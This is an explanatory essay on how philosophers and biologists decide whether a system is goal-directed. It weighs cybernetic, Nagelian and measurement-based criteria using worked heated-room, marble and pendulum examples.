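# Teleology Without Design: Judging Whether a System Pursues a Goal, and Whether the Goal Explains Anything

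## What goal-directedness is, and why it looked suspect

A system is goal-directed when it behaves in ways that bring about or maintain a particular outcome. Philosophers call that outcome the system's goal, or goal state, and call the study of goals and purposes teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end. Most examples come from living things. A salmon swims back to the stream where it hatched, a tadpole turns into a frog, and a human body holds the water content of its blood near 90 per cent. No engineer built them to do this, and philosophers disagree about whether they aim at these outcomes or merely reach them regularly.

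In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj (2023) imagines a rat in a maze with food at the centre. If the rat has a good nose and every entrance connects to the centre, it will reach the food from any entrance, going around blocked passages and climbing over hurdles. A marble released anywhere on the rim of a round bowl also ends up in one place, the bottom. Most people would say that the rat is after the food, but hardly anyone would say that the marble is after the bottom. Yet both reach a single outcome from many starting points, which philosophers call plasticity, and physics presumably covers every movement of both. The difficulty is to say what justifies treating them differently.

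### Goals, functions and intentions

Everyday speech blurs several notions that need to be kept apart here, including function and goal. A function is what a part or trait is for, as pumping blood is what a heart is for. A goal belongs to something that acts or unfolds, such as a behaviour, a process or a whole organism. Okasha (2022) observes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but that the antlers themselves cannot have a goal. Tugby, in *Teleology*, counts a household thermostat as a goal-directed system and says the function of its bimetallic strip is to gauge temperature. He also favours a theory on which a thing performs a function precisely when it contributes to a goal of some system. Rival theories define functions by a history of natural selection and give goals only a small role.

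A behaviour can have both a function and a goal, and the two often coincide. Saying that a bird's dance has the function of attracting mates is close to saying that attracting mates is its goal. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the two can differ, using the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. He took the goal of the movement to be constant light, since an experimenter can test for that with lamps, and its function to be a constant supply of oxygen. Okasha corrects the biology, noting that light is the main cue but that the plankton more likely benefit from something that goes along with light levels, such as escape from predators. Okasha is less convinced by Wright's further suggestion that the function might be a consequence of the goal. If the behaviour produces the goal and the goal produces the benefit, then reaching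 the goal also raises the organism's fitness and could equally be called the function. Despite the correction and this objection, the example shows that knowing how a behaviour benefits an animal is not enough to identify its goal.

An intention is narrower than a goal because it requires a mind that represents an outcome and acts to get it, as when a person sits down to write an article. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr reserved the word "purposive" for such behaviour and treated it as one kind of goal-directed behaviour, alongside others such as the regulation of body temperature. Students of animal behaviour often use "goal-directed" only for what Mayr called purposive, so they would describe an insect's flight towards a light as instinctive, whereas Mayr would call it goal-directed. The puzzle about the rat and the marble concerns Mayr's wider sense.

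### Causes from the future

A teleological explanation cites the outcome that something serves, as in "bees huddle together in order to keep warm." But the warmth comes after the huddling. If the explanation is causal, a later event seems to cause an earlier one, and few philosophers think that this ever happens. Tugby, who thinks this objection is mistaken, tentatively traces it to Spinoza's *Ethics*. It is also one of four objections that Mayr compiled in 1988 and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) sets out. The other three are that teleology posits a special life-force, that it conflicts with mechanistic explanation (explanation by parts, their activities and their arrangement), and that it attributes minds to things that have none.

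The problem is worse when the goal is never reached. Kodaj, following John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan, points out that an event that never happens cannot cause anything. If goals worked by causing things from the future, every goal-directed process would therefore succeed, but some fail. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a foetus develops towards the goal of becoming a healthy baby, but dies at three months in an accident unrelated to its development. Until then it was developing like any other foetus, even though there was no future healthy baby to cause that development.

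A defender might reply that the cause is the healthy baby in a nearby possible world where the accident does not occur. Kodaj answers, first, that merely possible things cannot act on anything. Second, the foetus's directedness would depend on another world whenever its development went wrong, although it ought to belong to the foetus itself, whatever happens later.

This rules out goals as future causes, but not goals altogether. Tugby uses the same fact, that ends can go unreached, to defend goals. A knife has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, so the claim that it has this function cannot be about a future cut that affects the present. The claim is at least partly about what the knife can do now. The two arguments are compatible, and together they imply that the cause must be something present. The dispute is over what that is.

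The backward-causation objection fails as a general refutation of goals, because several accounts of goal-directedness would place the cause before the effect. A person's intention exists before the action it causes. Mayr proposed an evolved program, chiefly a set of instructions in DNA, which exists before the process it guides begins. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science who wrote on the subject from the 1950s to the 1970s, looked instead to how a system's parts are organized. These accounts may have other faults. Okasha, for example, calls Mayr's program at best a metaphor, because gene expression often depends on triggers in the environment. As Tugby admits, it is harder to explain what it is about a thing's present state that directs it at an outcome it may never reach.

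### Minds where there are none

It seems easy to explain how a person can act toward a future outcome, since the person already has that outcome in mind. People are tempted to explain seeds and embryos the same way, and critics have long assumed that anyone who believes in natural ends must do so. Hobbes ridiculed the Aristotelians of his day for saying that heavy bodies fall because they endeavour to be below, as though stones had desires.

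Kodaj argues that attributing minds to things doesn't clarify what goal-directedness is, whether the attribution is literal or an analogy. Taken literally, it implies that a foetus forms plans in some hidden mind, and hardly anyone who says that a foetus has an end means that. Panpsychism, the view that all physical things have some form of experience, doesn't help, because panpsychists attribute feeling to things, and planning requires cognition. If the claim is only that a foetus resembles an agent, everybody can agree with it, because it leaves out how the two are alike, which is what we need to know.

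Andrew Woodfield tried to fill that gap in 1976. He proposed that the core notion of a goal involves wanting, and that a broader notion covers any process that comes from an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. Nagel replied that whatever complex of genetic material steers a tadpole towards becoming a frog is not like a desire or a belief in any useful sense. Okasha thinks Nagel has the stronger argument, but he draws a conclusion that Nagel would not have liked. The tadpole, the immune system and the courting firefly may seem to belong together only because they provoke the same reaction in observers. Many psychological studies suggest that people, from early childhood, see purpose where there is none and prefer purposive descriptions to mechanical ones.

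That suggestion deserves to be taken more seriously than the charge of hidden minds. A bias towards seeing goals makes confident attributions less reliable as evidence, but it does not show that any given attribution is false, because people with the bias can also recognize real goals.

### From Aristotle to teleonomy

Aristotle himself did not believe that stones have wishes, so the mockery of that idea does not apply to him. Plato had explained the order of nature by a divine craftsman working from outside it. Aristotle instead placed the source of an organism's development inside the organism, as a principle of change. He also denied that an end requires deliberation, remarking that even a practised craft involves none. In the seventeenth century, Bacon, Descartes and Hobbes rejected the use of final causes (Aristotle's term for the ends that things serve) in physics. Bacon wrote that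 the search for them, "like a virgin consecrated to God, produces nothing". Tugby notes that some historians think the extent of this rejection has been exaggerated. Robert Boyle, for example, held that mechanical and teleological explanations could both be true of the same organism.

Kant argued in 1790 that people cannot help understanding organisms as purposive, and that this appearance of purpose comes from the limits of human understanding. He also thought that growth and reproduction distinguish organisms from machines. Darwin later explained adaptation without a designer. His contemporaries disagreed about whether he had abolished teleology or rescued it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and he continued to write of "final causes".

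In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined "teleonomic" for systems that show goal-directed behaviour, so that biologists could describe them without Aristotle's final causes. He drew on cybernetics, the study of control by feedback, in which Norbert Wiener and two colleagues had proposed in 1943 that purposive behaviour in animals and machines is behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Mayr and others adopted the word but defined it in different ways. Introducing the term did not, however, explain what makes a system goal-directed.

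### Levels, and three possible verdicts

Deciding whether a goal is something over and above a mechanism requires a few terms for how larger facts depend on smaller ones. Realisation is the relation between a higher-level state and the physical state that constitutes it on a given occasion. When a car is in second gear, the realiser is a particular meshing of cogs. Multiple realisation occurs when different kinds of physical state constitute the same higher-level state on different occasions. Paying a ten-pound debt can consist in handing over a note, counting out coins or altering an entry in a bank's computer. The rat's heading for the food may be another case, since it may consist in a left turn one day and a climb the next.

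A property supervenes on a base when things cannot differ in that property without also differing in the base. The face in a newspaper photograph supervenes on the dots of ink, because the face cannot change unless some of the dots do, although a dot or two could shift without changing the face. Supervenience does not by itself imply reduction. A philosopher can accept that no two rats differ in their goals without a physical difference somewhere, and still deny that a goal is nothing more than an arrangement of neurons.

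There are three possible verdicts on the rat's goal. The first, which was Nagel's view, is that the goal is real but reducible, because having a goal is a matter of how the rat's parts work together. On this view the world is, in Tugby's phrase, teleological with a small "t", meaning that scientists are entitled to talk of goals but could in principle say everything in mechanical terms.

The goal may also be real and irreducible. Kodaj defines this possibility as a plastic and persistent disposition to reach the goal state (persistent in that it corrects for obstacles) that does not reduce to the properties of the system's parts or of anything outside the system. He mainly wants to make the idea intelligible, since nobody can rule out something they can't define. He leaves its truth to arguments about whether organisms or minds have properties that their parts cannot account for. Tugby goes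 further and defends irreducible directedness, basing it on causal powers, the present dispositions of things to produce effects. Kodaj finds earlier proposals of this kind too broad, because an electron has the power to repel other electrons but does not repel them for the sake of anything. If he is right, a power's being directed at its effect is not enough to distinguish the rat from the marble.

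The remaining view is that goals are only a way of talking. Okasha takes it seriously because the supposed examples of goal-directedness vary so much. Knowing how a salamander regrows a limb doesn't help a biologist understand how a salmon finds its stream. The harsh version of this view holds that talk of goals is a bias science should drop, and the milder version holds that it is a useful heuristic but not literally true. Okasha commits to neither. He thinks goals are an objective feature of the world only if goal-directed processes share something in their inner workings, most plausibly a representation of the goal state, and he considers it unsettled whether they do.

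The two old objections don't help us decide among these three verdicts, because none of them requires a cause from the future or a mind in a seed. We have to examine the systems themselves, starting with their behaviour. We can ask whether a system reaches the same outcome from different starts and despite disturbances, and whether we can distinguish it from marbles and other things that only look goal-directed. Then we can ask which outcome is the goal, including in cases where the system fails. Next, we can look inside the system to see whether physically different steps lead to the same result and why, and then ask where the goal came from and whether it depends on anything beyond the system's own parts. Whether naming the goal explains anything that the mechanism does not is best left until last, because the answer depends on all the others.

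## Test whether the outcome survives different starts and disturbances

The rat in the maze reaches the food from every entrance, and it also gets round a blocked passage. A system can have one of these abilities without the other. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls a system plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. He calls it persistent if it compensates for every disturbance within a certain range and so stays on course. He counts as a disturbance anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate.

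Neither definition contains the word "goal" or "purpose", which suits philosophers who, like Nagel, hope to reduce goals to mechanism. The definitions also let an observer test a system without knowing what is inside it. Tugby thinks this helps the theory that a part's function is its contribution to a goal. That theory would be circular if people had to know what the parts were for before they could identify the goal.

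### What to settle before testing

An experimenter testing a heated room must first decide where the system ends. A rise in the heater's output counts as the system's response to the cold only if the heater is part of the system. Otherwise, the room is receiving more heat from outside.

The outcome G must be specific enough that the room can fail to meet it, for example an air temperature between 18 and 22 degrees Celsius. The experimenter then lists the state variables, which are the quantities that can change and that affect G. Here they are the room's temperature, the heater's output and the rate at which the room loses heat, while the outdoor temperature is a variable of the environment. Stating a range of disturbances in advance also helps, because no system compensates for everything, and a heating system that can't keep the room within that range if the roof is missing may still do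 so reliably in January with the roof intact.

The experimenter tests plasticity and persistence in separate trials. To test plasticity, they start the system in different states, leave the surroundings alone, and see where it ends up. To test persistence, they make a change that threatens G and see whether anything in the system changes to protect G.

### Two heated rooms

Suppose that a room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. Its temperature, *T*, stops changing when the heater supplies heat exactly as fast as the room loses it. Write *E* for the outdoor temperature. With a heater that always gives 2,000 watts, the balance is

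2,000 = 100(*T* − *E*), so *T* = 20 + *E*.

The room therefore settles at 20 degrees when it is 0 outside and at 10 degrees when it is −10.

Now fit a heater with a thermometer, so that it gives 2,000 + 900(20 − *T*) watts. It adds 900 watts for every degree by which the room falls short of 20. The balance becomes

2,000 + 900(20 − *T*) = 100(*T* − *E*).

Collecting the terms gives 20,000 + 100*E* = 1,000*T*, so *T* = 20 + 0.1*E*. The regulated room settles at 20 degrees when it is 0 outside and at 19 when it is −10. At 19 degrees the heater gives 2,900 watts, which equals the heat the room loses when it is 29 degrees warmer than the outside.

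The same calculation works for a change inside the boundary. If someone leaves a window ajar and heat loss rises to 150 watts per degree, the regulated room cools by about one degree and the other room by nearly seven.

| Conditions | Room with fixed heater | Regulated room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C outside | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| −10 °C outside | 10 °C | 19 °C |
| 0 °C outside, window ajar | 13.3 °C | 19.0 °C |

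Both rooms are plastic. Let it be 0 outside, and start the room with the fixed heater at 5 degrees. It gains 2,000 watts and loses 500, so it warms up. Start it at 30 and it loses 3,000 watts while gaining 2,000, so it cools. Its net gain is always 100(20 − *T*) watts, which pushes it towards 20 from either side. The regulated room's net gain is 1,000(20 − *T*) watts. It moves in the same direction ten times as fast. (No heater gives negative heat, so above about 22 degrees this one simply switches off until the room has cooled.)

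Only the regulated room is persistent. A fall to −10 degrees outside counts as a disturbance because, without compensation, the room would end up at 10 degrees, below the 18 that G requires. G still holds in the regulated room because the heater puts out an extra 900 watts. It fails in the other room, where the heater's output is fixed.

This difference shows only if the disturbance lasts. If someone opens the window wide for ten minutes and then shuts it, both rooms return to 20 degrees. The room with the fixed heater has only started again from a lower temperature, which is plasticity, and nothing in it has compensated for the open window.

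The verdict also depends on which G the experimenter chose. If the experimenter widens G to anything between 5 and 25 degrees, the fall to −10 is no longer a disturbance, because both rooms stay within G whether or not anything compensates. If G is "20 degrees warmer than outdoors", the room with the fixed heater maintains it in all weather and the regulated room does not. The experimenter has to choose G before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards can make almost any stable system look persistent.

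### Four classical definitions

The earliest modern definition came out of the Second World War. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a current state and an intended one. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) accordingly defines teleological behaviour by the system's error, the difference between its present state and the goal. In negative feedback, this error determines what the system does next, and signals from the goal hold back outputs that would otherwise overshoot. In the regulated room, the error is 20 − *T* and the heater supplies 900 watts for each degree of it, whereas the fixed heater's output doesn't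 depend on any error.

The 1943 paper is not entirely consistent about how much feedback purpose needs. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but then gives examples of purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake striking at a frog too fast to correct the movement by sight. A charitable reading is that the snake needs a signal from the frog at some point, though not during the strike. In that case the strike is aimed but has no persistence once it has begun, so the snake misses if the frog jumps.

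Feedback can also defeat itself. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots its moving target, receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and swings ever more widely until it misses altogether. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. The regulated room can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that warming it by one degree takes a million joules, and that the heater reads the thermometer only once an hour. A room that starts one degree too cold will be about two degrees too warm an hour later, and four degrees too cold an hour after that. If the heater reads the thermometer every ten minutes, the temperature settles. So the presence of a feedback loop doesn't guarantee persistence, which depends on the loop's timing and strength too. (Systems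 that keep missing their goals raise a further problem, about how anyone can tell what the goal was.)

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) offered a definition that doesn't require a loop. He called it directive correlation, and it concerns a response R, a simultaneous environmental circumstance E, and a later outcome G. Some combinations of R and E lead to G, and others don't. R is directively correlated with E if some earlier variable influences both, and every possible value of that variable produces a combination that leads to G. Sommerhoff named the earlier variable the coenetic variable, from the Greek for "common".

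In the regulated room, the coenetic variable is the arrival of cold weather, which makes the room lose heat faster and, through the thermometer, raises the heater's output. The heater produces 2,000 watts when the outdoor temperature is 0 and 2,900 when it is −10. If these outputs were swapped, G would fail, because 2,000 watts at −10 leaves the room at 10 degrees and a steady 2,900 watts at 0 heats it to 29. The room with the fixed heater fails Sommerhoff's test because the weather doesn't affect the heater's output. The definition has the advantage of covering the snake as well as the thermostat. The frog's position before the strike influences both where the frog is when the snake arrives and where the snake aims, so response and circumstance can match without any correction during the strike.

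R. B. Braithwaite gave a simpler definition, based on counting conditions. Kodaj, who builds his own account of goals on it, dates the idea to 1947, and Braithwaite stated it formally in *Scientific Explanation* in 1953. Under some sets of surrounding conditions, a system in a given initial state will go through a chain of events that leads to G, and under others it will not. Braithwaite called the collection of all the sets that lead to G the variancy. If the variancy has more than one member, the behaviour is plastic, and the larger the variancy, the greater the plasticity.

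The rooms' variancies follow from the equations above. If only the weather varies and G is 18 to 22 degrees, the room with the fixed heater reaches G when the outdoor temperature is between −2 and 2, and the regulated room reaches it between −20 and 20. Braithwaite's definition counts both rooms as plastic, but the regulated room's range is ten times as wide. The definition also counts as plasticity some of what Tugby would call persistence, because it lets the surroundings vary as well as the starting point. That makes it easy to apply, but the size of the variancy doesn't show whether the system did anything to produce it. A room with very thick walls and a tiny fixed heater would be no better than the fixed-heater room above at holding 20 degrees against a lasting change in the weather. A room in a place where the weather never changes would need no regulation.

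Nagel's 1961 definition is the most detailed of the four and looks at how the parts of a system respond to one another. Tugby sets it out in symbols. The system S has parts A, B, C and so on, and the state of S at a given moment is the list of the states its parts are in, (A*x* B*y* C*z*…). When S is in G, a primary variation is a change in one part that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed the same. S is "directively organized" with respect to G if, when a primary variation occurs, the other parts change so that S is still in G a little later, or is heading back to it. Adding a variable for the environment extends the definition to outside disturbances. Nagel also required G to be distinctive of the system, which rules out accidental by-products.

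Systems meet the definition to different degrees, because they differ in how many primary variations they can absorb. Tugby remarks that any minimum number would be somewhat arbitrary, and Nagel did not set one. The regulated room shows how the range can shrink without changing the system's basic organization. If the heater can give no more than 3,000 watts, it reaches its limit when the outside temperature is about −11. Below that, the room cools by one degree for each degree the outside temperature falls, as it would with a fixed heater, and it drops out of G when the outside temperature reaches −12 instead of −20.

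Nagel also required that the state variables be independent of one another, or "orthogonal", meaning that the state of one part at a given moment must not by itself fix the state of another part at that moment. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that keeps a steam engine's speed steady by controlling the flow of steam. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, because only the linkage connects the two, not a law of nature. A heater and a thermometer are independent in the same sense, because any temperature can occur with any heater output once the wire between them is cut. By contrast, the heat that escapes through a given wall depends on the temperature difference by physical law, and there is no linkage to disconnect. Nagel wanted this requirement to exclude passive systems such as the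 marble in the bowl, which otherwise seem to meet his definition.

### Turning the definitions into measurements

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, quantify both properties. They first had to redefine plasticity. A thing that wanders at random along a line or over a flat surface will eventually reach any point from any starting place, unless a barrier or a repelling force stops it, so asking whether a system can reach G from many starts is too lenient. Lee and McShea ask how directly it gets there. They plot typical journey length against starting distance from the goal, fit a straight line, and divide 1 by its slope. A system that always heads straight for the goal has a slope of 1 and scores 1. If each extra metre of distance adds two metres to the journey, the score is 0.5.

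Their measure of persistence is the share of moves that bring the system closer to the goal, with a correction for luck. If *g* moves out of *N* go the right way, and a random mover would go the right way with probability *R*, then

persistence = (*g*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*).

A random mover scores 0 on average and one that never makes a wrong move scores 1. *R* is a half on an open line, but walls and corners change its value. A bacterium at the edge of a dish tends to move towards food at the centre even if it can't detect the food, because it has few other ways to go.

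Lee and McShea tried these measures on *E. coli* and on a person. The bacteria came from an earlier experiment in which they swam along a channel with a steadily rising concentration of an attractive chemical. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random direction, and the runs get longer when the concentration is rising. Over most of the channel, only about 52 per cent of half-second moves went up the gradient. In one typical stretch, 13,748 of 26,303 moves did, for a persistence of 0.045. Plasticity was much higher, at 0.71 for bacteria reaching a line partway up the gradient and 0.50 for a line nearer the top.

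Those plasticity scores are probably too high, because the calculation included only bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them. Lee and McShea see no reason to expect this to cause a systematic bias, but a time limit excludes the longest journeys, and presumably excludes more of them among the bacteria that started furthest away. Excluding them would flatten the slope and raise the score.

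The subject had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one fingertip along the lines of a grid with points about 2.5 centimetres apart. Over 40 runs, the subject first noticed the warmth at an average distance of about four grid units. At three to four units from the source, 85 of 120 moves went closer, compared with about 53 expected by chance, and persistence was 0.48. Between four and twelve units, persistence varied from 0.09 to 0.26. Lee and McShea suspect that even this exceeds chance mainly because the subject could see the edges of the plate and turned back towards unexplored parts. Plasticity was only 0.18. The grid accounts for a little of the shortfall, because the finger had to follow its lines while the starting distance was measured in a straight line. Even a perfect searcher would therefore sometimes have scored less than 1.

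Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and varies with circumstances, as the person's persistence did with distance from the heat. The experiments support this well. They also conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, since the bacteria scored low on one and high on the other, while the person did the reverse. The experiments are weaker evidence for this, because Lee and McShea say that scores from such different set-ups cannot be meaningfully compared. Their thought experiment makes the point better. In it, one person works constantly towards a goal, but in tiny zigzags, almost all of which gain a little ground. Another drifts aimlessly most of the time and occasionally makes a long dash straight at the goal. The first is persistent but not very plastic, and the second is the opposite.

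The measures cannot tell anyone whether a system is goal-directed in the first place. Lee and McShea set no threshold, and they assume that the goal is already known, attracts the system and stays put, which excludes a rabbit running away from a fox. They also assume stable surroundings. (They do not assume McShea's separate theory that an external field guides goal-directed systems.)

With the weather steady at 0 degrees, every temperature change in either heated room is towards 20, and neither room takes a detour. Both would score a perfect 1 for persistence and for plasticity, although the fixed heater never responds to anything. Lee and McShea treat a disturbance as a push to a new position and count what happens next, so their scores don't account for a lasting change in the surroundings. Changing the conditions and measuring again, with G kept where it was, distinguishes the two rooms.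 At −10 outside, a room at 15 degrees with the fixed heater moves away from 20 at every step and scores −1. The regulated room, also starting at 15, moves towards 20 at every step until it settles at 19.

### Grading systems by how far ahead they look

A person who turns up the heating in the afternoon after hearing a frost warning seems to show foresight that no thermostat has. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, propose to classify goal-directed systems by this foresight, which they call the temporal depth of a system's generative model. A generative model assigns probabilities to hidden states of the world and to the observations those states produce. Its depth depends on how far it extends into the past and future, and in particular on whether it covers the consequences of the different actions the system could take.

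The proposal rests on the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes self-organising systems as if they were keeping surprise low. The surprise of an observation *o* under a model *m* is −log *P*(*o*|*m*), which is large when the model made *o* improbable. Variational free energy, *F*, adds a penalty for bad guesses about the hidden states *s*:

*F* = −log *P*(*o*|*m*) + KL[*Q*(*s*) ‖ *P*(*s*|*o*,*m*)].

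*Q*(*s*) is the system's current guess, and the KL term measures how far that guess is from what the model implies, given the observation. This term is never negative, so *F* is never less than the surprise. A system can lower *F* by improving its guess, or by acting so that it observes what the model predicts. An animal that is too hot can register the heat or find shade.

Beni and Friston argue that many systems fit this description without having goals in the fuller sense. They compare a cooling cup of tea, natural selection and a woman about to drink the tea. The tea cools toward room temperature at a rate that depends only on the present temperature difference. Natural selection works on the organisms that exist and doesn't weigh alternatives, though it can look as if it anticipates what a species will need. The woman adds cold milk because she expects it to prevent a scald, or takes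 a small sip to find out how hot the tea is. She is reducing expected free energy, which is how bad she expects the results of a course of action to be, minus the information she expects to gain from it. Beni and Friston reserve the term "genuine agency" for systems like her.

Rosenblueth and colleagues had already graded behaviour by prediction in their 1943 paper. They placed an amoeba that follows a stimulus below a cat that runs to where the mouse will be, which requires the cat to predict only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order prediction, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the stone and the target, and shooting with a bow is of a higher order still. Their scale measures how many things a system must predict at once, whereas Beni and Friston focus on how far ahead it predicts and whether its forecast includes its own possible actions.

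Neither scale can replace the test for persistence. Both heated rooms have a temporal depth of zero, because each responds only to its present state, but only one holds its temperature when disturbed. Depth is useful for comparing systems that have already passed the test. Even then it is more a plan than a measurement, since Beni and Friston report no depth for any actual system, and their examples fall into two classes instead of along a scale. They also warn against treating the features of such models as literal features of the systems being modeled, so it is unclear how an observer could tell whether a system has a deep model or only behaves as though it does.

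The timing of the compensation would be some evidence. The regulated heater can add heat only after the room has begun to cool, so it always settles slightly below 20 degrees in cold weather. The person who acts on the forecast can start before the room cools. If a system regularly compensates for disturbances before they affect it, and stops when an experimenter removes the warning signs, then something in its present state must carry information about what is coming.

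## Rule out systems that only look goal-directed

The test for persistence gives the expected answer for the two heated rooms, but the marble in the bowl is harder to classify. Critics have long used the marble against Nagel's system-property theory, which holds that having a goal is nothing more than plastic and persistent behaviour produced by a system's present organisation. They argue that if the marble passes the test, either marbles have goals or the theory is incomplete.

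### The marble and the barriers

The marble is clearly plastic, since it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the rim. A lasting disturbance tests its persistence better than a flick does, because a marble that rolls back after a flick has only started again from a new place. Suppose the bowl has a radius of 20 centimetres, G is that the marble stays within 3 centimetres of the bottom, and a steady breeze pushes the marble sideways with a tenth of its weight. The breeze would roll the marble off a level table, but in the bowl the marble moves about 2 centimetres to one side and stops, because the slope there pushes it back as hard as the breeze pushes it out. The further the marble is from the bottom, the harder the slope pushes, much as the regulated heater gives more heat the further the room falls below 20 degrees.

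The slope's push may not count as compensation. The room with the fixed heater also loses less heat as it cools, so it settles at 10 degrees instead of cooling forever, yet nobody would say it resists the cold. Perhaps the slope's push is likewise just part of how marbles settle. But then we need to explain why the heater's extra output is different. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, an entry in an online reference work on cybernetics, a stable system returns to equilibrium without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed one must actively intervene to maintain a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. Work can't be the whole difference, though, because the fixed heater uses 2,000 watts all day without correcting anything.

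Kodaj changes the disturbance instead. If someone fixes barriers to the inside of the bowl until it resembles a maze, the marble gets stuck on its way down, whereas a rat would find a way round. This is good evidence that the two differ, and an observer can collect it without looking inside either. But Kodaj goes too far in concluding that the marble is obviously not persistent, because no system compensates for every disturbance. The regulated room can compensate for a frost, but if someone diverts the heater's warm air out of the window, the room has no other way to warm itself. The marble can still compensate for a breeze, so the barriers show only that it can handle a narrow range of disturbances.

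### Waterfalls, gravity and thick walls

A reviewer of Kodaj's paper objected that his definition would make even a waterfall goal-directed. Kodaj replies that a waterfall is neither plastic nor persistent. If someone diverts the river near its source, it won't curve back to fall from the same cliff, and if someone builds a dam at the cliff, the water won't flow round it to the pool below. He is right about the diversion, but the second claim depends on the dam's height, because water rises behind a low dam until it spills over. A river is a harder case than a waterfall. If G is reaching lower ground, a river reaches G from many sources, filling hollows and running round hills on the way. The barrier test that rules out the marble often fails to rule out water, so it can't be the only thing that separates rats from passive systems.

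Gravity seems persistent for a different reason. The Sun attracts the Earth wherever the Earth is, and nobody can prevent it. Kodaj answers that there are no gravity shields, so nothing could count as an obstacle, and gravity overcomes every obstacle only vacuously, just as all unicorns love jazz because there are no unicorns. He therefore requires that the persistence not be vacuous. This requirement is reasonable whatever one's view of goals, because a test that nothing could fail gives no evidence about what passes it.

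Kodaj adds that when people obstruct an electric force, it doesn't go round the obstacle. His example, a nonconducting material placed between two charges, has the physics backwards, because electric fields pass through insulators, though weakened, whereas a grounded metal enclosure screens them. His point holds if the obstacle is a grounded metal enclosure, since the screened force doesn't reach the other charge by another route.

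The thick-walled room also appears to resist disturbance without responding to it, but unlike gravity, it can fail. As before, warming the room by one degree takes a million joules. With thicker walls, it loses only 5 watts per degree, so with a fixed 100-watt heater it settles at 20 degrees when it is 0 outside. If the outdoor temperature drops to −10, this room is at about 18.7 degrees after eight hours, whereas the thin-walled room with the fixed heater has cooled to 10.6. Nothing in the thick-walled room changed in response to the cold, although an observer who checked both rooms in the morning might conclude that it had protected G. If the cold continues, the room falls below 18 degrees about 12 hours after the cold began and eventually settles at 10, like the thin-walled room.

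Principia Cybernetica Web calls this effect buffering, the passive absorption of disturbances, and lists it with feedback and feedforward as one of three methods of regulation. That classification is sensible for an engineer who wants to keep a room warm, but a wall that slows heat loss isn't persistent in Tugby's sense, because it makes no compensating change. A cold night that would leave the room within G anyway isn't a disturbance, so an observer can't use it to judge persistence.

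### The pendulum and Nagel's independence requirement

A pendulum in a steady wind behaves like the marble in the breeze. It hangs at an angle and swings back when the wind drops. Nagel meant his independence requirement to exclude both. Physical law fixes the force that pulls the bob back from a given distance, and the pendulum has no linkage to disconnect like the one between a steam engine and its governor.

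Okasha calls the requirement somewhat obscure, and one reason is that Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau works through the candidates in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. If at least two independent variables must govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and the local temperature, which changes the band's length, both affect its swing. So do most real pendulums, which are also affected by air resistance and other factors. If instead at least two independent forces must restore the goal state, as when the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, a steel bob hanging above a magnet qualifies, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back.

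Requiring the two restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnet, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood. Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces does not help either. It excludes the pendulum, but it also excludes every goal-directed system that is working properly, because such a system stays on course through restoring forces that match the disturbance.

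Nagel's last version allows the match if the system itself, and not the laws of nature alone, brings it about. Bedau answers that the bowl also helps bring about the match. If someone shatters the bowl, nothing pushes the marble back, just as nothing controls the engine once someone disconnects the governor.

The marble's behaviour, like the engine's, depends on law and structure together. Nagel could reply that the cases differ somewhat, since disconnecting the governor leaves both the arms and the engine free to take any value, whereas shattering the bowl leaves no restoring force to vary. This difference helps him little, because someone could bend the bowl instead of breaking it, and a marble at the same distance from the centre would then meet a different slope.

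A last proposal, which Bedau takes from Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between disturbance and correction in a goal-directed system must not be simple and direct. Bedau responds with a deliberately absurd pendulum. Its steel bob hangs from a rubber band beneath a balloon, over an electromagnet, and a second pendulum is attached to it. The apparatus is in a chamber without gravity, a distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the temperature in the chamber depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causes are remote and complicated, but the pendulum still has no goal.

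This argument works well against complexity as a criterion, but less well against feedback. Nothing in Bedau's machine measures how far the bob has moved and adjusts the magnet to correct it. Tugby describes negative feedback as a second way to exclude pendulums and marbles. He thinks it complements independence, because it is hard to find a feedback system whose controlling variables are tied together by law. Bedau says in a note that accounts based on feedback face similar objections, but none of his pendulums contains a feedback loop. If someone added a sensor that strengthened the magnet as the bob moved away, the pendulum would control position as a thermostat controls temperature, and people who call thermostats goal-directed would have little reason to exclude it.

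So Nagel's requirement has a principle behind it, although "independence" describes it poorly. In both the governor and the thermostat, one part's state depends on the error and changes what another part does. An engineer can disconnect the two parts, and both will still work. This also explains why the heater's extra output counts as compensation but the slope's push does not.

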